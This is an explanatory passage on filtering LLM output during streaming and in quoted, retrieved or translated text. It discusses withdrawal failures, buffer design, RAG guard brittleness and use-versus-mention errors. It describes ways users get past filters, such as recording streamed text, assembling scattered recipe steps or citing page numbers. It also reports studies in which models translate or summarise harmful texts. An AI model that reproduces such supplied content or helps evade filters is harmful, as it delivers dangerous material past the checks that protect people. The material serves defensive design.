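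The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has withdrawn text after showing it to users, although the text was politically sensitive and not dangerous instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that when users asked about Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek began typing out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed a message that the subject was beyond its scope. When the German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan's status, the answer disappeared seconds later.

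In both cases, the entire answer was deleted and replaced. An application could instead withdraw only S4 to S8 and leave S1 and S2 in place, but a user who sees specific sentences disappear learns which ones the filter flags as sensitive.

Withdrawing text also doesn't remove copies that readers have already made. DW quoted the deleted Taiwan answer in its article. The technology site Futurism described a screen recording in which DeepSeek's text about the "Tank Man" photograph appears and then vanishes. Someone trying to obtain a secret recipe could also record the screen, or have a program save each token as it arrives.

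Withdrawal can still work fairly well against accidental exposure, but it offers almost no protection against deliberate extraction. At 80 tokens a second, the model reaches the end of S8 in under two seconds. Someone who reads four words a second has read only six or seven words by then, so most of the recipe will disappear unread if the filter acts immediately. A slower model or check gives the reader more time.

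### A buffer for secrets with a fixed pattern

A short buffer can be enough when a filter searches only for fixed patterns, such as access keys. nr-llm, an extension for the website system TYPO3, originally recorded such secrets only after sending the complete answer. *ADR-088* (2026), Netresearch's design record for nr-llm, explains how the extension now masks them during streaming.

Whenever new text arrives, the program redacts the buffered text again and sends everything except the last 128 bytes, about the length of two short sentences. The program therefore rejoins a secret split across two chunks before deciding what to send. At 80 tokens a second, this delays the displayed text by roughly a third of a second. If the operator hasn't installed a filter that can redact, the program sends answers without buffering them.

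The program always searches the original text, not the redacted version. Suppose it masks batch codes made of "OQ-" followed by at least six digits. It receives "OQ-123456" and replaces it with "OQ-\*\*\*", and then the next chunk adds "789". If it searched the redacted text, it would find "OQ-\*\*\*789", which doesn't fit the pattern, and would send the last three digits to the user. In the original text, "OQ-123456789" still fits, so the program masks the whole code.

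#### Finding a safe place to cut

In a long answer, the program must discard old text from the buffer to save memory, but it must not cut through the middle of a secret. It tests a possible cut by checking whether

redact(head) + redact(tail) = redact(head + tail)

where the head is the text before the cut, the tail is the text after it, and the plus sign joins two texts. Suppose the pattern is "black garlic" and the cut would fall after "black g". Neither half contains the full pattern, so redacting them separately leaves both unchanged, and joining them restores the secret. Redacting the whole text masks it. The two results differ, so the cut isn't safe. A cut after the full stop in S3 gives the same result both ways, so the program can discard everything before it.

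Netresearch's earlier design had no such test. Once its buffer reached 50 kilobytes, it passed later text through without redaction, so any secret there could leak. The current design instead drops the middle of any single unbroken match longer than one megabyte. Part of a credential can still leak if the opening that identifies it is longer than the 128-byte buffer and falls across the final boundary. Netresearch tests the whole procedure on random inputs by checking that the pieces sent to the user, joined together, match a redaction of the complete answer.

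#### Why the test doesn't work for meaning

For "black garlic", the program needs only a few more letters to determine whether the pattern is complete, and nothing after that can change the result. But later text can always change the meaning of S4. When the model has written S6, a cut between S4 and S5 looks safe because the filter passes the text before it, the text after it and both together. Then S7 and S8 make S4 part of a recipe. Even if the model had written only unrelated tips up to that point, it could add a sentence much later identifying four of them as the ones the company uses in its sauce.

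A filter that scores each sentence alone passes Netresearch's test at every sentence boundary. It ignores how sentences combine, so redacting them separately gives the same result as redacting them together. For such a filter, passing the test can show that the program hasn't cut a sentence in half, but not that a sentence is safe to release.

A full-window buffer uses a fixed limit in place of the missing test. With W = 6 and S = 1, the filter releases S4 when the window from S4 to S9 passes the check. If the recipe's last step came in S12, that would be too early. A wider window reduces this risk, but the operator can't rule it out by examining the buffered text.

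### When to switch streaming off

A filter can mask a secret without stopping the answer, but some filters also need to block an answer completely. Netresearch concludes that nr-llm can't enforce such a block once streaming has started, so a hard block requires delivering the answer without streaming.

Operators should turn streaming off when even part of a procedure could do serious harm, or when its steps might be spread across the whole answer. They should also turn it off when another program receives the answer and might run it as code, email it or save it before a withdrawal notice arrives. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns more generally that streaming makes moderation harder, because partial answers may be harder to evaluate.

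The delay depends mostly on the length of the answer. At 80 tokens a second, the user waits two seconds for 160 tokens and 20 seconds for 1,600. For short answers, the wait is often worthwhile because the filter can check the whole answer, select sentences to remove and repair the remaining text before the user sees any of it. For long answers with only minor risks, a full-window buffer is usually a better compromise.

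Some security products give the developer no choice about holding text back. According to F5's *Streaming for AI Guardrails*, the company's platform collects the complete answer and checks it before returning anything, even if the application requested a stream. F5 acknowledges that this breaks the live typing effect.

Even with the display switched off, the filter can check the hidden text as the model writes and stop a harmful answer early. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, stopping at the first flag saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the test collection. A filter that redacts and continues doesn't save these tokens, since the model still has to write S9 and S10.

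An operator can also turn streaming off only for suspicious requests. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, a small classifier sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one. If a similar classifier were used to select which answers to hold, about nine in ten would still stream. It would need to classify the request before the model starts writing, because if it flagged the exchange only at S5, the user might already have S4.

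Turning off streaming doesn't by itself preserve the harmless sentences. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure normally returns no text for a non-streaming request if the filter flags the answer, although in rare cases it may return part of a long answer. The buyer would therefore usually lose the advice in S1 and S10 unless the operator ran a separate redacting filter.

The operator also needs a rule for checks that never finish. If Azure's filter is down or takes too long, the service delivers the answer unfiltered, and the application has to detect this by looking for an error message in the results. Unfiltered delivery may be acceptable for a shop's chatbot. But if an operator has switched streaming off because the answers could cause serious harm, the application should treat the error as a failed check and withhold the text.

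## Quoted and extracted text

Many answers contain text that the model didn't write. A search assistant copies passages from web pages, a summariser may build its summary from sentences in a report, and a translation tool turns a whole document into another language. A filter can run the same checks on this text as on the model's own writing, but an answer drawn from a harmless source can still be harmful.

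### Forty sentences apart in the book, side by side in the answer

Suppose a public cookbook of 200 sentences contains S4, S5, S7 and S8 as unrelated tips, at sentences 30, 70, 110 and 150. A filter screens the book in windows of six sentences. No window contains two of the tips, so every window passes. A user then asks an assistant which of the book's tips the makers of Old Quay sauce follow, and the assistant lists those four, which puts the complete method in a single window.

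The filter can correctly pass the book and flag the answer, because the answer connects the tips with each other and with Old Quay sauce, while the book does neither. Text selected from a source may therefore need to be flagged even when the source passes.

A wider window over the book wouldn't help much. The tips span 121 sentences, so by the coverage rule the filter would need windows of 122 sentences at a stride of two, and about 97% of each window would be other cooking advice. The filter can't check every possible selection in advance either, because there are 64,684,950 ways to choose four sentences from 200. A search assistant can also take each tip from a different website, and then checking the sources can't find the recipe because none of them contains it.

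The layout of the extracts matters too. If the assistant quotes each tip with the sentence before it and the sentence after it, the answer has twelve sentences, and the tips are the second, fifth, eighth and eleventh. No six-sentence window contains more than two of them. With k extracts and c sentences of context on each side, the distance from the first step to the last is

L = (k − 1)(2c + 1) + 1

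sentences. For four extracts, that is 4 sentences with no context, 10 with one sentence on each side and 16 with two. Answers like this are usually short enough for the filter to score whole, which avoids the problem.

### Extracts that leave their warnings behind

Extraction can also cause false alarms. Suppose a summariser shortens S10 to "Counterfeiters refill used bottles", dropping the advice to send the bottle back. If the full sentence scores 0.38 and the fragment 0.62 (both invented), a filter with a threshold of 0.50 passes the first and flags the second. The same can happen when the extract omits a heading such as "How to spot a fake".

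Such an alarm is sometimes partly justified. If a source describes a dangerous step and then explains how to avoid injury, an extract with only the step is more dangerous than the source. Adding the warning back to the answer improves both the text and the score.

Some services already fetch more text around an extract. According to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*, customers can set Amazon's Bedrock service to search their documents in small pieces, called chunks, and then replace each match with the larger parent chunk that contains it. The parent chunk is more likely to include the warning, but it also adds harmless text that can dilute a harmful passage.

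Another option is to give the source passages to the classifier without showing them to the user. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents related to a request and adds them to it before the model answers. Five guard models judged the same queries and answers twice, once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the query and once without. A reliable guard would reach the same verdict both times.

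For 6,795 harmful queries, the passages changed an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on queries and 8.4% of the verdicts on answers. Of the changed verdicts on queries, 72% went from correct to wrong. The researchers also checked a sample of 150 changed verdicts on answers by hand and found that 64% had gone from correct to wrong.

Another test used 1,569 harmless queries from collections designed to provoke false alarms. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of the changes were for the worse. The passages seem to make guards more likely to return a "safe" verdict, which corrects some false alarms but also lets some real harm go undetected.

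A single passage caused most of this effect, and randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts. When She and colleagues then told the guards to ignore the retrieved text, fewer verdicts changed on answers for all five guards and on queries for three. But for four guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on queries were for the worse.

The experiment shows that a threshold set without source passages may be wrong once the operator adds them, so the operator should calibrate the filter on inputs that include them. It doesn't test whether a guard benefits from the warning that belongs to an extract, because these passages were general encyclopedia text next to a query.

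### Source, extract or answer

The filter can screen the cookbook, each extract, the assembled answer or all three. The table uses W = 6 and S = 2 for the book and assumes the answer contains only the four tips.

| What the filter screens | Sentences read | What it misses | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book, by sentence and by window | 788, once | selections from distant pages or several books | many checks, and a wrong flag affects every user |
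| Each extract alone | 4 per answer | harm that depends on the combination | extracts without their warnings |
| The extracts together | 4 per answer | harm that the classifier underrates | missing warnings, and harmless lists of tips |
| All three | 788 once, then 8 per answer | only what all three miss | any of the above |

If many people use the book, screening it adds little reading per answer, less than one sentence each over 1,000 answers. But the operator has to screen it again when the book or the rules change, and a search assistant on the open web may first encounter a page when a user asks about it.

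If each of the three checks wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, together they wrongly flag at most 1.5%. The checks also cost money. When Amazon's filter blocks an answer, AWS charges for checking both the prompt and the answer, and for running the model.

An operator who can run only one check should screen the assembled answer, because it is what the user receives and the only text that contains the selection. Screening sources is also useful for open secrets such as S3. If the filter removes S3 before the model reads the source, the model can't paraphrase it. Amazon's service also lets customers filter searches by document labels, so the sauce company could label its recipe file confidential and exclude it, but this wouldn't address four tips in a public cookbook.

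Commercial products differ in how they check retrieved text. NVIDIA describes separate checks for removing sensitive data from retrieved chunks and for validating the answer before delivery. According to AWS's *Include guardrails in your flow in Amazon Bedrock*, customers using Amazon's tool for building workflows can attach a filter to a document search only if a model writes an answer from the results. An application that shows users the retrieved passages directly needs its own check.

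### Harmful text supplied for a harmless task

Sometimes the user supplies the source text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (March 2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues gave nine language models 1,357 harmful texts and asked the models to do ordinary tasks with them, such as translating or summarising. An uncensored language model had written the texts, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier service, had flagged every one as harmful.

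On average, the models produced harmful translations of 51% of the texts and harmful summaries of 40%. Only 7% of the new posts they wrote on the same topic were harmful. The models were therefore much more likely to reproduce harmful content from a supplied text than to add their own.

Chu and colleagues told six models to check 94 of the texts, all hate speech, for safety before translating them. The share of harmful translations from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to 28%, and the other five models stayed below 5%. The models could apparently recognise the harm but often didn't check for it without a reminder.

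The researchers then used the same 94 texts to test four external filters, three versions of Llama Guard and the Moderation API. Each filter read the user's input before the model translated it. When the input contained only the harmful text and the request, at most 5 of the 94 harmful translations (5.3%) got past the original Llama Guard, and none got past the other three filters.

In the main test, each of the 94 harmful texts was the second of four passages. The other three were the same every time and came from news sites, with 250 to 350 words each. The filter processed the input either whole or in chunks of at most 300 words. Two people judged each translation, and the table shows the percentage of harmful texts that led to a harmful translation. The first figure in each cell is for the whole input and the second is for chunks.

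| Translating model | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.6 / 9.6 | 9.6 / 2.1 | 9.6 / 0 | 1.1 / 0 |
| Vicuna | 43.6 / 21.3 | 44.7 / 8.5 | 37.2 / 2.1 | 5.3 / 1.1 |
| Llama 2 | 10.6 / 3.2 | 8.5 / 1.1 | 9.6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama 3 | 47.9 / 21.3 | 50.0 / 10.6 | 43.6 / 3.2 | 2.1 / 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 / 33.0 | 86.8 / 17.0 | 77.7 / 3.2 | 4.3 / 1.1 |
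| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.1 / 31.9 | 69.1 / 14.9 | 60.6 / 3.2 | 5.3 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.7 / 31.9 | 83.0 / 16.0 | 69.1 / 3.2 | 5.3 / 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.4 / 34.0 | 95.7 / 17.0 | 75.5 / 3.2 | 5.3 / 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 93.6 / 34.0 | 97.9 / 17.0 | 78.7 / 3.2 | 5.3 / 1.1 |

The filters are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the translating models. Gemma's figures are low because it seldom produced a harmful translation, not because the filters worked better. Qwen3 translated almost everything, so its row best shows how well the filters worked. Since 92 harmful translations reached the user, Llama Guard 2 must have passed at least 92 of the 94 inputs when it read them whole, and it passed at least 16 when it read them in chunks.

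Splitting the input into chunks helped every Llama Guard version considerably, which is consistent with the news text having diluted the harmful passage. Texts in this group average 276 tokens, or roughly 200 words, about a fifth of the whole input.

The Moderation API's lead is harder to judge because Chu and colleagues kept only texts that it had flagged. This almost guaranteed its perfect score on the texts alone. It probably also explains some of the API's advantage in the other columns, since the test excluded texts the API tended to miss.

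The study also does not report a false-alarm rate for the filters, and three fixed news passages would be too few to estimate one. This is a serious gap because an operator who splits every long document into chunks runs many more checks, each of which could raise a false alarm.

The experiment tested only input checks. An output filter would check the translation, so it would have to work in the target language (traditional Chinese in the study's example). Each of the 94 texts was harmful by itself, so the experiment also didn't cover procedures that are harmful only when assembled and that can be split across chunks.

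### Reporting a claim and making it

Philosophers would say that "Old Quay sauce is poisonous" uses a claim and "The rumour that Old Quay sauce is poisonous is false" mentions it. A classifier that reacts mainly to the words the two sentences share will flag both.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured this error on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech or misinformation. They paired each harmful statement with a reply to it. The longest run of words each pair shared averaged 3.4 words.

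GPT-4 wrongly classified 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 11.1% and 22.1%. Google's Perspective flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. One fake-news classifier flagged 97.9% of the replies to misinformation, but it also flagged nearly all the original misinformation, so it hardly distinguished between the two.

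The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of the replies for which it answered this question correctly and 15.8% of those for which it answered incorrectly. This supports the explanation that confusing use with mention causes many of the errors. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced them.

These models are old, so current filters may do much better. The hate speech figures also have margins of error of several percentage points. Gligorić and colleagues point out that journalists, teachers, lawyers and people giving personal testimony also have to repeat harmful language. But they tested only counterspeech, and a news report may be harder because it often repeats a claim without condemning it.

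The distinction matters much less for instructions. A newspaper could write that the company's cooks warm the soft ingredients for five minutes before blending, and criticise the company for keeping this from its customers, but the reader would still learn S7. An operator's rules should therefore consider whether a speaker endorses a statement when the harm is hate speech or misinformation, but a lack of endorsement shouldn't excuse a working procedure.

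#### Windows that cross the edge of a quotation

A window can separate a quotation from the words that introduce it. Suppose the assistant writes "The company denies the following account" and then quotes eight sentences. With W = 6 and S = 2, the windows cover sentences 1 to 6, 3 to 8 and 4 to 9. The second and third windows don't contain the introduction, so the classifier may treat the disputed account as the assistant's own claim. A window at the end of a quotation can contain both a quoted insult and the assistant's comment on it, and the classifier may attribute either to the wrong speaker.

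It is better to let windows cross the edge of a quotation and to label each sentence with its speaker. If every window ended at the edge, no window would contain the whole method when S4 and S5 are in the quotation and the assistant adds S7 and S8 as its own advice. The filter can also repeat the quotation's introduction at the start of any window that begins inside the quotation. Because anyone can type quotation marks, the filter should take the labels from the program's record of what it retrieved.

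### Cuts inside a quotation

A filter can rewrite the model's own sentences, but it has to keep the source's exact words in a quotation. If it removes something, it needs to mark the place, usually with an ellipsis in square brackets. If the filter replaces an unclear "it" with "Old Quay sauce", the new words also belong in brackets. The program can then compare the unbracketed text in the quotation with the source, character by character.

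A correctly marked cut can still reverse the meaning. Suppose a newspaper quotes a former cook:

> People ask whether I trust the label. I did for years. Then I saw the black garlic.

If the filter removes the last sentence of the cook's quotation because it names the secret, the reader sees "People ask whether I trust the label. I did for years. [...]" This makes her seem to trust the label. The ellipsis shows that something is missing, but not that the missing sentence changed her answer. The assistant could instead drop the quotation and write that she no longer trusts the label.

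A translation can't preserve the source's exact words, but readers expect it to be complete. They often can't read the original, so they are less likely than readers of a quotation to notice an unmarked cut. Any omission should therefore be marked, unless the marker itself would reveal what was removed.

### Masking, paraphrase or a bare citation

If the filter blocks the assistant from quoting the cookbook's S7, the filter can mask the sentence, have the model paraphrase it, or give only the book's title.

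Masking leaves the rest of the quotation exact and is easy to audit, but it can distort the source, as in the example of the former cook. It works best when the surrounding text makes sense without the missing part. If S7 is the whole quotation, masking leaves nothing to quote.

A paraphrase can preserve the point without the detail, for example "The author also gives advice on preparing the mixture." But it can also keep too much of the original. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the harmful summaries took nearly all their content from the supplied texts. In some other answers, a model declined to translate a text but offered a politer version that was still harmful. The filter has to score the paraphrase as new text, and the answer must not present it in quotation marks.

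A bare citation contains no harmful text and can't misquote anyone. It suits a reader who wants to verify that a source exists, such as a historian, but is of little use to someone who needs the content explained. Page numbers in a citation can also reveal harmful information. If the assistant says that the company follows the tips on pages 14, 31, 52 and 77, anyone with the book has the recipe, and the filter would find nothing to flag. To withhold the selection, the assistant should cite only the book.

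Paraphrase is usually best for quoted instructions if the user needs only the general idea, because the assistant can leave out quantities and steps without misquoting anyone. For a quoted insult or false claim in a news report, masking a word or two is often enough.

### Whether public text should face a lower bar

Some people argue that a filter should be more lenient with text that is already public. The cookbook is in every library, so blocking S7 does little to protect the company and frustrates people who want to cook. A strict filter would also hinder journalists, historians and researchers, who often need exact words from unpleasant sources. The argument is stronger when the user supplies the text, because the user already has it.

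OpenAI has made a similar distinction in its rules for its models. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, summarises two categories. Restricted content includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data, which the model may transform if the user provides it. Prohibited content covers only sexual material involving minors, which the model may not transform even if the user provides it. OpenAI planned to publish new versions regularly, so the current wording may differ.

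The main counterargument is that finding, choosing and ordering passages is itself help. Someone who picked four sentences from the cookbook at random would have about a one in 65 million chance of finding the right four tips. A good cook would do far better, but would still have to read the book, discard dozens of plausible tips and test the rest. The assistant's list saves that work. The same reasoning supports classifying a compilation of unclassified facts when the compiler has contributed expert judgment.

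Translating a text the user already has can also make it available to new readers. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model translating advice on bullying people from English into French. They argue that models should follow the standards of human translators. The ethics code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, they say, requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production. They also cite Tarek Mehanna, whom an American court convicted of supporting al-Qaeda through acts that included translating books and videos into English.

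Applying that standard strictly would cause problems, because people who study extremism or moderate online forums need accurate translations of the material that a cautious translator would refuse. The texts in the study were also severe cases, so the results don't show how a stricter model would treat a history book or a court record.

The disagreement narrows if the operator asks what the assistant adds to the public source. Copying one passage that the user has named adds little, so a higher threshold is reasonable. Translating a dangerous text adds more, especially if few people could otherwise read it. If the assistant searches many sources, picks out the steps that work and puts them in order, its answer should face the same threshold as one it writes itself, because the reader ends up with the same instructions.
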